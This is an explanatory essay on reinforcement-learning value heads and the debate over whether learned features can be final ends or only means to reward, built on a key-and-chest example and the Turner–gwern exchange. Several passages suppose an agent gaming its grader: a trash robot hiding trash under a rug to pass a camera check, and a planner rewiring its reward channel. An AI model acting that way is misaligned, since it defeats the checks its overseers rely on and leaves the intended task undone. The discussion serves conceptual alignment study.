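# Can the Features a Value Head Reads Be Final Ends When Value Estimates Expected Return?

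## Value heads, returns and final ends

A value head is the part of a reinforcement-learning network that estimates how much reward is still to come. It bases this estimate on features, which are quantities such as "key held" that earlier layers compute from the network's input. Can an agent with a value head want one of those features for its own sake, as a final end, or can it want features only as a means to reward?

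### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state s, meaning everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The task's designer chooses the rule that sets the reward. In chess the natural choice is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end of the game. The rule or network that selects the agent's actions is its policy.

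A single reward is a poor measure of how well an agent is doing, because a good move may lead to reward only much later. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the return, the sum of all rewards from a given moment onward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return.

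The value function V gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a particular policy. The value depends on the policy, so a winning chess position has a much higher value for a player who knows how to finish the game than for one who doesn't.

Reward and value are both numbers attached to states, and people confuse them often enough that Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the confusion first among practical pitfalls. A state that brings no reward can still have a high value if it leads to large rewards later, and a state that brings a large reward can have a low value if it leads to bad outcomes.

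The Bellman equation ties the two quantities together:

V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)]

Here r(s) is the reward the agent receives on leaving s, and E is the average over possible next states, given the policy and the environment. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, express the right-hand side as an operation, R + γPV, where P is the table of transition probabilities under the policy. Applying this operation repeatedly to any initial guess of the values converges to the true V. A learner can therefore start with poor estimates and improve them by moving each one closer to the reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows.

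### A key and a chest

In a simple example, an agent starts without a key, picks one up, and uses it to open a chest. It receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the open-chest state, which ends the episode. It receives no other reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Reward on leaving | What comes next | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0 | Key held | 0.81 |
| Key held | 0 | Chest open | 0.90 |
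| Chest open | 1 | End state | 1 |

The values come from applying the Bellman equation backwards. Nothing follows the end state, so the open chest has value 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Holding the key has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, and starting without it has value 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81.

These figures assume a policy that always goes straight for the chest. Suppose instead that the agent, once it has the key, opens the chest only half the time and otherwise wanders until the episode ends without reward. Then the key state is worth 0.45 and the starting state about 0.41, although neither the key nor the chest has changed.

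The task is a simplified version of Keys and Chests, a test environment that Barnett proposed in 2019. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an implementation, adapted from an existing maze game, that rewards the agent for every chest it opens. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built their own version for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), with a mouse in a 13 × 13 grid containing up to ten keys and ten chests. Opening a chest gives a reward of 1 and uses up one key. They apply the philosophical terms directly to the reward function, saying that under the goal of collecting chests, keys have no intrinsic value but have instrumental value, since no chest opens without one.

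In a maze of this size, the value of a key depends on the layout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a short detour to gather several keys can be the best choice if it delays the next chest only slightly and lets the agent open later chests sooner. There are too many arrangements of walls, keys and chests to work this out separately for each, so agents in such environments estimate values with a network.

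### From features to a value estimate

Such a network has two stages. Most of its layers turn the raw input into a list of numbers, the features, written φ(s). The value head then turns the features into a single number:

V̂(s) = w·φ(s) + b

The hat marks V̂ as an estimate of V, so it may be wrong. The head multiplies each feature by a weight from w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula for language models, where the value head replaces the layer that scores each word in the vocabulary as a possible next word. Some designers use a small network in the head instead of a single weighted sum. The head often shares layers with the policy, so that both read the same features, but in other systems it has a separate network. Trainers use its estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, and the part of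 such a system that estimates value is called the critic.

A feature need not correspond to anything a person has a word for, but some plainly could. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give their agent an input that includes a grid layer showing the mouse's inventory, with one cell per key. A network needs very little computation to turn that layer into a number that is 1 when the mouse holds a key and 0 otherwise.

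Training the head means adjusting the weights so as to shrink a squared error:

loss = (target − V̂(s))²

averaged over the states the agent has visited. Trainers have two common choices of target. One is the observed return: let the episode run to its end, add up the discounted rewards that actually came, and use the total. The other is the bootstrapped target r + γV̂(s′), the reward just received plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next state. *Start Classifying* (2026), a paper on critics for language models, describes regression on a bootstrapped return as the typical practice there, and proposes to recast the prediction as a classification problem. That changes the form in which the critic learns and represents its target. The thing it predicts is still return.

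The key-and-chest task shows the difference between the targets. Suppose all three estimates start at zero and each update corrects its estimate completely (real training takes small steps). With observed returns, one episode is enough, because the returns from the starting state, the key state and the open chest are 0.81, 0.90 and 1, and the estimates take those values. With bootstrapped targets, the first episode changes only the estimate for the open chest, because the next state's estimate was still zero when the agent passed through the earlier states. The second episode brings the key state's estimate to 0.90, and the third brings the starting state's to 0.81. Reward therefore affects the key state's estimate only through the chest's estimate, and any error in the chest's estimate carries over. For example, a chest estimate of 0.6 would give the key state a target of 0.54.

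In modern systems, this training also produces the features. Lyle and Rowland note that deep reinforcement learning fits φ and w at the same time, from one loss. In the idealised version of this process that they analyse, the error at a state changes each weight at a rate proportional to how active its feature is there, and changes each feature at a rate proportional to its weight. The value loss therefore doesn't change a feature whose weight is zero. Where rewards are rare, a network may settle into predicting roughly zero everywhere, with all its weights near zero and its features frozen.

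Lyle and Rowland also show that value estimates can reflect more than reward during training. In the simpler setting of a table of values, with no reward anywhere, the true value of every state is zero, and bootstrapped estimates eventually converge to it. Before they do, they take on a pattern that reflects which states lead to which. If the chest's estimate happens to start at 0.3, the key's estimate moves toward 0.27 before both fade. Training on observed returns doesn't produce this pattern. The result doesn't change what V̂ converges to, but practical training stops before convergence.

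### Final and instrumental ends

An end is final, or terminal, when someone wants it for its own sake, and instrumental when they want it because it leads to something else they want. This old distinction is hard to maintain in ordinary language, and in his 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to state it so that the two kinds of end can't be confused.

Yudkowsky's example is a brother who wants to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia and wants to save her life. English uses the same verb for both. We can't distinguish the two by saying that the penicillin is desirable only on condition of its consequences, while her life is desirable unconditionally. He would not save her if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, yet nobody would conclude from this that her life was only ever a means. Yudkowsky therefore describes a decision system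 instead of relying on English. In this system, the two kinds of value have different types in the programmer's sense, like whole numbers and decimals in a language that does not allow one to be converted into the other.

The system has four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. The utility is 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. An action's expected utility is the sum, over outcomes, of utility times probability. This is 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it, and the system picks the action with the larger value. Although both are real numbers, utility is a property of outcomes and expected utility is a property of actions.

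Keeping these types separate helps to catch errors in argument. Suppose a philosopher claims that a mother cares only about her own happiness. Someone objects that mothers have died pushing their children out of the way of trucks, and the philosopher answers that such a mother must have valued that choice more than the alternatives. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, because the philosopher has switched from a claim about which outcomes have utility for her to a claim about which action had the highest expected utility. The second claim is true of every choice an expected utility maximizer makes, whatever its utility function contains.

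The four parts don't include instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes. Instrumental values appear once the model includes the chain of events between them. If some event B reliably leads to a wanted outcome C, a planner can save effort by looking for a way to reach B. Treating B as worth reaching is a shortcut in the calculation, and the planner should discard it wherever B fails to lead to C. B's value also depends entirely on beliefs. A brother who became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, with no change in his utility function. Similarly, if an agent of this kind has a utility function that mentions only open chests, a key is worth having because the agent believes it makes open chests more likely. If the agent learns that the chests have been welded shut, the key becomes worthless to it.

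Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, apply the distinction to reinforcement learning. They let the reward function express a person's terminal goals, so a state with high value but no reward is an instrumental goal. They also prove that a method for learning rewards from people's choices can confuse the two. In their model, people choose between possible next steps by considering both immediate and anticipated reward, but the learning method assumes that they consider only immediate reward. Given enough data, the method learns a reward function equal to the value function, up to a constant. In the maze, a person who prefers picking up a key to wandering would teach the learner to reward keys.

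The mistake can have serious consequences. Marklund and colleagues construct an environment with three states, where an agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state (reward −1) to reach a very good one, then wait a long time before it can try again. If the mistaken reward function gives even a modest reward to the intermediate state, its best policy is to stay there forever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward function. The proof covers only this environment, and it concerns the ends of the human whose goals the reward function is supposed to capture. It does not address whether a trained agent's ends match the reward function it was trained on.

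A value head's output does not distinguish these types. The Bellman equation adds the reward to the discounted future value, so the open chest's value is 1 + 0 and the key's is 0 + 0.90, but the head outputs only the sum. If the task also had a coin that gives a reward of 0.9 when the agent leaves it and ends the episode, a well-trained head would output 0.90 for both the coin and the key, though only the key is a mere means by Marklund and colleagues' definition. The architecture does not distinguish the types either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists both a value head and a reward head, which scores the quality of a model's response. Each outputs one number, and they differ in the loss that trainers use to fit them.

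So if "key held" is a final or an instrumental end for the agent, something other than the number 0.90 must make it one. One candidate is the training target, which was return throughout. Another is the feature's effect on the agent's choices, which might be the same whether or not any reward follows.

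## The argument that every feature is instrumental to reward

On one view, the training target settles what kind of end a feature can be. The argument goes like this:

1. Trainers fit the value head only to predict return.
2. A feature gains weight in the head only so far as the weight improves that prediction.
3. A feature's weight therefore expresses its bearing on reward, and nothing else.
4. So anything that matters to the agent through its value head matters as a means to reward.

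The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a value head is whatever part of the network trainers fit to returns. But the premise doesn't cover the features underneath, which often have other sources. Designers often train a network to predict other quantities from the same features, because this tends to improve performance. Lyle and Rowland describe auxiliary tasks such as predicting the return under a different reward function, discount factor or policy. In their experiments on Atari games, agents did well when they also learned to predict the future totals of random signals. A feature may therefore exist for reasons unrelated to reward. This is compatible with the argument, because the feature's weight in the value head still comes from the value loss. The other two premises are easier to judge with numbers.

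### Weights in the key-and-chest task

Suppose the network has computed two features, "key held" and "chest open", each equal to 1 when true and 0 when false, and suppose the agent still has the key after opening the chest. The head then reproduces all three correct values with

V = 0.81 + 0.09·key + 0.10·chest

The reward depends only on the chest. The key has a weight of 0.09 only because picking it up brings the agent one step closer to a reward of 1, which raises the expected return from 0.81 to 0.90. So far the argument describes the key well.

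However, the weights are a poor guide to what earns the reward. The chest has barely more weight than the key, even though all of the reward depends on the chest and none on the key. The constant accounts for most of the value, because an agent that always goes straight for the chest can already expect most of its return at the start.

The weights can also change while the reward rule stays the same. If the agent opens the chest only half the time once it has the key, the key's weight falls to 0.045 and the chest's rises to 0.55. If the discount factor is instead 0.99, both weights shrink to about 0.01. If opening the chest used up the key, as it does in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze, the key feature would go back to 0 in the open-chest state, and the chest would need a weight of 0.19 to bring the total to 1. "Bearing on reward" in the third premise must therefore have the fairly weak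 meaning of how much the predicted return changes with this feature when the other features stay the same, given the agent's current policy.

Now add a light that shines exactly when the chest is open. The reward rule ignores it. With a third feature for the light, the head computes

V̂ = 0.81 + 0.09·key + a·chest + (0.10 − a)·light

This gives the correct value in every state the agent visits, for any a. The chest can have all of the 0.10, the light can have all of it, or the light can have 0.30 and the chest −0.20. The loss is zero in each case, so more training of the same kind won't favour one split over another.

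The split depends instead on how learning happened to go. In Lyle and Rowland's idealised model, an error changes each weight in proportion to how active its feature is. If both weights start at zero and both features switch from 0 to 1, the weights receive identical updates and finish at 0.05 each. If the light's feature switches from 0 to 2 instead, perhaps because the light is bright and easy to detect, its weight grows twice as fast as the chest's and is also multiplied by 2 in the value estimate. The light then contributes 0.08 of the 0.10 and the chest 0.02, even though the reward is the same.

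So the second premise is false as stated, because the light has weight but adds nothing to what the chest could have predicted alone. Applying the premise to groups of features repairs it. The chest and the light have a combined weight of 0.10 because together they predict that much return. But the repaired premise doesn't support the argument's conclusion, which is about each feature individually.

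### A means, a sign and what earns the reward

The three features relate differently to reward, as becomes clear when someone produces each one by hand. The last column below assumes that the chest and the light each have a weight of 0.05.

| What someone does | Relation of the feature to reward | True expected return | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands the agent a key at the start | Means | Rises from 0.81 to 0.90 | Rises from 0.81 to 0.90 |
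| Opens the chest for an agent with a key | What earns the reward | Rises from 0.90 to 1 | Rises from 0.90 to 1 |
| Switches on the light while the chest is shut, for an agent with a key | Sign | Stays at 0.90 | Rises from 0.90 to 0.95 |

Only the key is instrumental to reward. The light is evidence that the chest is open, but it does not help bring about reward, and it is no longer useful as evidence once someone can work the switch. An agent that valued the light as a means would be mistaken about what the light causes, but this agent's value estimate is perfectly accurate in every state it met during training.

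The word "instrumental" doesn't fit the chest either without a further assumption. In Marklund and colleagues' usage, an open chest is the one terminal goal in this task. Calling it a means as well requires treating it as a means to the number the agent receives on leaving, which assumes that the agent is ultimately after that number. Perhaps some agents are, but the premises describe how trainers adjust weights and don't include this assumption.

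### Meaning, origin and correction

Someone could accept these distinctions and still hold that every weight in the head depends on reward, however the feature is labeled. This might be a claim about what the estimate means, how the weights arose, or what further training would do to them. People easily confuse these claims, which need different support.

The claim about meaning is that V̂ is a forecast. When the key adds 0.09, it adds 0.09 to a prediction of return. Similarly, a surveyor might add £10,000 to the estimated sale price of a house because it has a garden, whether or not she likes gardens. By the same reasoning, no weight in a value head could express a final end, because the head's output is only a prediction of return.

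But the numbers alone don't make the output a forecast of this particular reward. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards determine policies in language models, proves that for any continuous function that assigns a number to each state and action, there is some reward function for which those numbers are exactly the best achievable returns. A head that is wrong about chests is therefore exactly right about some other reward, and calling it a wrong forecast requires something besides its output, such as the targets that trainers used. The surveyor comparison also leaves out how the estimate is used. If a buyer with no other preferences always bought the house with the highest estimate, those numbers would work as the buyer's preferences, whatever the surveyor meant by them.

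The claim about origin, that each weight got its size from errors in predicting return, is broadly true, apart from the arbitrary split between chest and light. But how something came to matter to an agent doesn't determine what matters to it now. Someone may come to like a song because it used to play at good parties, and still like it when there are no more parties. The pseudonymous writer gwern gives a larger example in *All of gwern's Comments + Replies*. Evolution selected human brains for spreading genes, yet in modern conditions almost everyone pursues other things. The exceptions, such as serial sperm donors, number perhaps hundreds among billions.

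The claim about correction is stronger, and gwern defends it in a reply to Alex Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). The dispute is about AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a network that estimates how good a position is with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and uses their results to choose the current move. Turner had denied that training the network on reward and adding search makes the whole system care about reward. Gwern argues that it does, because the value estimates derive from reward and the system eventually corrects them and converges. If the search goes on long enough, it reaches the end of every line of play, and errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the result. On this account the network is only a cache, a store of results that saves the search from repeating work.

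As evidence, gwern points to how such programs behave. When ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, and when behind, they take large risks. Only wins and losses pass up the search tree, so the margin of victory doesn't affect which move they choose. That they give up pieces for a better chance of winning is good evidence that captured pieces are not final ends for them.

The reply relies on two different kinds of correction, though. Search corrects an estimate when the agent makes a decision, by looking ahead to what follows. Training corrects it later, by changing the weights after a prediction has gone wrong. Suppose someone welds the chest shut. An agent that searches two steps ahead, with a model of the world that includes the weld, finds that the key no longer leads to reward and ignores it immediately, without any change to its weights. Yudkowsky's brother responds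 in this way when he learns that penicillin doesn't help. An agent that relies on the head alone, and has no feature for the weld, still estimates a value of 0.90 for holding the key. That estimate falls only after failed episodes have changed the weights. Elsewhere gwern draws much the same contrast, arguing that planning agents will outperform agents that have to suffer predictable losses before they abandon a habit that no longer earns reward.

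Search therefore supports the instrumental reading, but only for a limited class of systems. A chess program has the exact rules of the game and can detect a win. In most environments, an agent has to predict both the next state and the reward, and those predictions may be as inaccurate as the value head's estimates. Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward when most of its competence comes from searching directly on reward. The disagreement is about systems like AlphaZero, in which much of the competence comes from learned estimates.

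For training to correct the estimates, it must also continue, the agent must keep visiting the states where its estimates are wrong, and the network must be able to represent the right answer. Turner's earlier post *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) notes that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy hold only under certain conditions. In another exchange with Turner, gwern expects that most deep reinforcement learning agents won't converge fully outside simple problems like the board game Othello. Turner answers that developers stop training language models well short of convergence because continuing would waste computing power, so the relevant case is a network stopped early.

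Even unlimited training would not change the light's weight, because there is no error to correct as long as the light and the chest always occur together. Turner argues more generally, against gwern's appeal to convergence, that many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same optimal policy.

Better training also wouldn't make removability a test of whether a feature is a means or what it is a means to. If the designers stopped rewarding open chests, further training would remove the chest's weight as well as the key's. Value training changes the weights directly, which a change of belief does not, so if an agent's final ends were stored there, training would change those too. The claim about correction is most useful as a prediction that an agent will lose most of its mistaken attachments if it keeps training on a stable reward in states it keeps visiting, but it doesn't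 show what the agent is attached to in the meantime.

### The reward implied by an estimate

While an estimate is still wrong, it is possible to express the error as a reward. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward from the values:

implied reward(s) = V̂(s) − γE[V̂(s′)]

The average is over next states under a fixed policy. If the estimates are correct, this returns the real reward function. If the head overrates the key, it returns something else:

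| State | Correct V̂ | Implied reward | V̂ with the key overrated | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.045 |
| Key held | 0.90 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chest open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an estimate of 0.95 for the key and 1 for the open chest, holding the key has an implied reward of 0.95 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.05. The starting state's implied reward changes too. Its estimate of 0.81 is now too low for a state that leads to 0.95, so its implied reward is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.95 = −0.045. Discounted to the start, the two cancel, because −0.045 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0. In general, the discounted sum of the extra implied rewards along an episode equals the error in the estimate for its first state. If bootstrapping later raises the starting estimate to 0.855, the implied reward there becomes 0 and the starting state is overestimated too.

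Bootstrapped training corrects value estimates by making the implied reward match the real reward at each state. The average error at a state is the real reward plus γE[V̂(s′)], minus V̂(s), which equals the real reward minus the implied reward. For the overrated key, this error is 0 − 0.05, so training lowers the estimate until the implied reward reaches zero.

This calculation is a standard tool in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Researchers there usually work with Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The inverse Bellman operator turns Q back into a reward. Garg and colleagues defined a version of it in *IQ-Learn* (2021), for a setting that also gives the agent a bonus for varying its choices, and proved that for a fixed policy each Q corresponds to exactly one reward function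 and vice versa. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the operator without the bonus, which is the closest match to the formula above, and notes that it is invertible because the discount factor is below 1. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) estimates values from behaviour, uses the same calculation to get a "Bellman-implied reward target", and then trains a reward network to match it.

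Some systems are deliberately trained to have particular implied rewards. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short behaviour clips. The usual method fits a reward model to those choices and then trains an agent on it. Hejna and Sadigh instead adjusted Q directly, without a reward model, until its implied rewards agreed with the choices. On robotics and control benchmarks, this did about as well as more complicated methods. The implied rewards in such a system carry information about what people prefer because they were fitted to people's choices. By contrast, the key's 0.05 was not fitted to anything and is what remains of a prediction error.

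Still, the 0.05 can affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent chooses whichever next state has the highest estimate, and it can take either the key or a coin that gives a reward of 0.92 and ends the episode. It takes the key, because 0.95 is more than 0.92, and gets a return of 0.90. An agent with accurate estimates, trained on a reward function that gave 0.05 for holding the key, would make the same choice. For someone who identifies an agent's final ends by finding a reward function that its choices serve, this is a reason to count the key as a final end.

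The same choice also fits an agent that cares only about chests and is wrong about what keys lead to. With no reward for the key, an estimate of 0.95 would be correct if the next state were worth about 1.06. The formula excludes that reading because it treats the next state's estimate as fixed and counts the remainder as reward. It also treats the policy as fixed. If the agent opened the chest only half the time, the same three estimates would imply a reward of 0.50 for holding the key, ten times as much. It would be odd if getting worse at using keys were enough to make an agent care more about them for their own sake.

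Inferring a reward function from behaviour leaves even more possibilities open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that adding any bounded function of the state to Q changes the implied rewards but not the part of IQ-Learn's objective that fits an expert's choices. Identifying a single reward function requires a further assumption, such as a known reward for one particular action.

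An implied reward also belongs to a whole state, so it can't show which feature is responsible. If a fault turns the light on as soon as the agent picks up the key, the head that gives the chest and the light 0.05 each again estimates 0.95 for that state, and the implied reward is again 0.05. The key's own weight is correct, and the extra value comes from the light.

An implied reward can also exist without any real reward. In Lyle and Rowland's setting without reward, once a value estimate of 0.3 for the chest has raised the key's estimate to 0.27, the implied reward is 0.3 for the chest and 0 for the key. According to these implied rewards, the key is purely a means to an open chest, even though opening the chest was never rewarded.

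Even an untrained network has implied rewards. Suppose its random starting weights give values of 0.2 for the starting state, −0.1 for holding the key and 0.4 for the open chest. The formula then gives implied rewards of 0.29, −0.46 and 0.4. The −0.46 comes from random weights, so it isn't evidence that the network dislikes keys.

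## The reply that reward is not the optimization target

The argument that every feature is a means to reward assumes that an agent trained on reward seeks reward. Alex Turner denies this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and the view that learned features can motivate an agent in their own right draws on his post.

### Reward as an update

Turner argues from what reward does during training, which is to change the network's weights so that the agent becomes more likely to act in similar ways in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is computing things about trash, the can and its own arm, so the update strengthens rules such as "if the trash detector is active near the centre of view, grab". If the network computes nothing about the button, the update has no button-related rule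 to strengthen. Turner expects a robot with this history to end up caring about putting trash away. It may later learn that the button causes the updates, but that gives it no reason to seize the button, because pressing it would only make the robot more inclined to press it again.

Turner originally wrote in the post that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he replaced this with the broader claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, since training can also build new computations.

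Turner concludes that trained agents won't come to value reward intrinsically and as their main concern, though capable agents will probably have a weaker interest in it. Turner also regards reward functions as schedules of updates, not as statements of how good each outcome is. In a 2026 talk about what reward might correspond to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on the concept. Reward should supply update signals, and it should also be what the agent tries to achieve. On Turner's view, reward meets only the first demand.

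Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. For example, a person like this would rather have the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the reward. Because the definition is about the agent's choices, an agent can meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

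Turner argues that training that selects for agents that get high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Turner also cites evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without making people aim at it.

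The claim of equal selection holds only if reward always matches success at the task during training. Suppose the trash robot's reward comes from a camera that checks whether the floor looks clean. In 5 rooms out of 100, there is too much trash to clear in time, but the robot could push it under a rug. A robot that aims to clear trash gets the reward in 95 rooms, while one that aims to pass the camera check gets it in all 100, so selection favours the second. Human and automated graders often make this kind of mistake.

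Training still may not produce the policy that would earn more reward. Steven Byrnes, who models the human brain as a reinforcement learner, notes that reward and task completion may go together in the first examples an agent meets, and that the agent might come to want either one or both. Other parts of the training method, such as penalties on large weights, can also favour a policy that earns slightly less. Byrnes would therefore say only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward, and would limit the discussion to a more specific class of algorithms. The camera example doesn't contradict this weaker claim, which is about what training can produce, not what it usually produces.

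### A head that only predicts

Turner's account is about a policy. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, each weight changes after an action by

change = step size × return × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and the last term measures how strongly each weight affects that probability. Suppose an agent holding the key goes to the chest half the time, and a single weight connects "key held" to that choice. For a standard two-way choice, the last term is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1 and a return of 0.9, one success raises the weight by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045. The next success raises it again by slightly less, so holding the key has more and more influence over what the agent does.

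A value head learns by a different rule:

change = step size × (target − V̂(s)) × feature

If the estimate for holding the key is 0.50, a return of 0.90 raises the key's weight by 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. If the estimate is 0.95, the same successful episode lowers the weight by 0.005. If the estimate is 0.90, the weight doesn't change. In a value head, then, reward moves the estimate toward the return, whether the estimate was too low or too high, rather than strengthening whatever led to the reward.

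A value head doesn't need to belong to the agent whose returns it predicts. If someone fitted one to recordings of another agent's episodes, the weight on "key held" would reflect that agent's prospects. In the trash robot example, each reward makes grabbing more likely, but fitting a value head to recordings doesn't make any action more likely. A weight in the head affects behaviour only if something else uses the estimate to choose or train actions.

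Other parts of Turner's argument carry over better. Training a network on some quantity doesn't by itself give the network a feature for that quantity. The key-and-chest head needs only the key and the chest to predict return perfectly, and its input need not include the reward. Even if the network had a feature for "reward just received", the head would give it weight only where it helped to predict further reward. The key-and-chest task ends with the reward, so the feature wouldn't help there.

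We can also apply Turner's definition to an agent guided by such a head. Suppose an agent with the key always moves to the state with the highest estimate, using the earlier formula of 0.81 + 0.09·key + 0.10·chest. It can open a chest whose reward someone has disconnected, or press a new button that gives a reward of 1 and leaves the chest shut. The head estimates 1 for the open chest and 0.90 for the button, so the agent opens the chest. A reward optimizer would have pressed the button. The agent opens the chest even though the head learned all its weights by predicting return.

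The result may not last if training continues, because the estimate for the disconnected chest will fall until the agent tries the button, and the button's estimate will then rise. If the features distinguish the two, the agent ends up choosing reward without the chest. Turner's definition doesn't specify how much experience an agent may have of the new situation before its choices count, and for an agent of this kind the answer depends on that amount.

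The selection argument applies to value heads with the same qualification as before. If a light always accompanies the open chest, the head can divide its weight between the two in any proportion, much as a red object can stand in for the goal. If the light sometimes shines over a shut chest, the two features no longer predict return equally well, and training moves weight from the light to the chest. Imperfect correlations therefore push the head toward whatever the reward rule depends on, which is an open chest in this task and what the camera records for the trash robot. Both are still features of the agent's surroundings, but caring about what the camera records is much closer to caring about reward than most designers would like.

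### From not wanting reward to wanting a feature

Even if Turner is right that the trash robot doesn't want reward, the robot may not want trash in the can for its own sake. It might want something else that coincided with reward, such as the sound of the lid closing. It might want the trash gone as a means to an end other than reward, such as a clear floor to drive across. Or it might have nothing worth calling an end, only a large set of rules that make it grab trash when trash comes into view.

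Gwern gives an example of this last possibility from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. A small network with no input chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, and training with REINFORCE teaches the network to choose left every time. If someone swaps the rewards after training stops, the network keeps choosing left and gets nothing. It clearly isn't pursuing reward, but that doesn't mean it values the left lever, because it has no way to represent levers or what happens when it pulls one.

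If someone disconnected the trash robot's button, each of these robots would carry on as before, at least until further training changed them. Continued effort without reward is evidence that reward isn't the robot's end, but it doesn't distinguish between the alternatives. The same problem arose for the overrated key, which the agent might have wanted for its own sake or merely misjudged.

Conversely, proof that an agent wants reward would not settle whether it also wants some feature for its own sake. People want many things for their own sake, and an agent could likewise have both reward and open chests as final ends. Turner's claim removes one reason for thinking that features can only be means, but showing that a particular feature is a final end takes separate evidence of how the feature affects the agent's choices and what the agent believes will follow from it.

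### Planning on a reward function

In September 2023 Turner added a note that limits the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free agent doesn't predict what its actions will lead to before it chooses. PPO, which is widely used on language models, normally trains a value head alongside the policy, so the post still covers some systems with value heads. In those systems the head helps to train the policy but doesn't choose actions. The note excludes methods such as Q-learning, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated return. Whether a feature in the head can be a final end matters most for these agents, because the estimates directly determine their actions.

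In a footnote to the post, Turner goes further than the note and expects to reach similar conclusions about agents that do plan with a model. The exception is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans to maximize reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would optimize reward but doubts that real training leads toward anything like it. Turner also doubts that tree search would optimize reward if a neural network scored the positions where the search stops, as in AlphaZero. Turner offers this as an expectation, without an experiment or a detailed argument.

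Critics reply that an agent which plans on a reward function does aim at reward. It simulates the results of several plans, adds up the reward in each, and carries out the plan with the largest total. That description is fair, but "planning on a reward function" can mean two things. One planner might contain the reward rule itself, such as a line of code that returns 1 for an open chest, and apply it to each simulated future. Another might predict the number that will arrive on its reward channel.

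The two planners agree as long as nobody interferes with that channel. Suppose the agent could rewire it to read 1 with the chest still shut. The planner that applies the rule scores that future 0, because the chest isn't open. The planner that predicts the signal scores it 1, and prefers it to opening the chest if rewiring is quicker. Only the second planner pursues reward as something distinct from open chests. For the first, an open chest has utility in the same sense that the sister's survival does for the brother in Yudkowsky's example, and the key is a means to it. The objection therefore gives less support than it seems to for the view that every feature is instrumental, because a planner built around the reward rule aims at whatever the rule scores, which may well be a feature.

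Chess programs are of the first type, so gwern's claim that AlphaZero optimizes the reward of winning could equally mean that it aims at won positions.

Gwern also argues that the claim is still open to objection when it is limited to model-free training, again using the example of the two levers. This time the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the levers' rewards are swapped now and then during training. After training ends and the weights are frozen, someone swaps the rewards once more. The network picks the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the other. Model-free training has produced a network that works out which lever gives the reward and follows the reward when it moves. The training algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the information available to the network. A value head that reads only "key held"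 and "chest open" couldn't respond in this way however long it trained.

### Reasoning about graders in language models

In the original post, Turner also answered the suggestion that an agent might start with thoughts about reward, which training would then strengthen. Turner asked why an early agent in a blue room would think "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it" any more than it would think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, do it". A new network has neither thought. But a language model has already trained on a huge amount of text, much of it about rewards, tests and grading, before it begins reinforcement learning. In 2025 Turner acknowledged having overlooked this in the original answer, and added that training on human feedback may well strengthen such thoughts and that the question is empirical.

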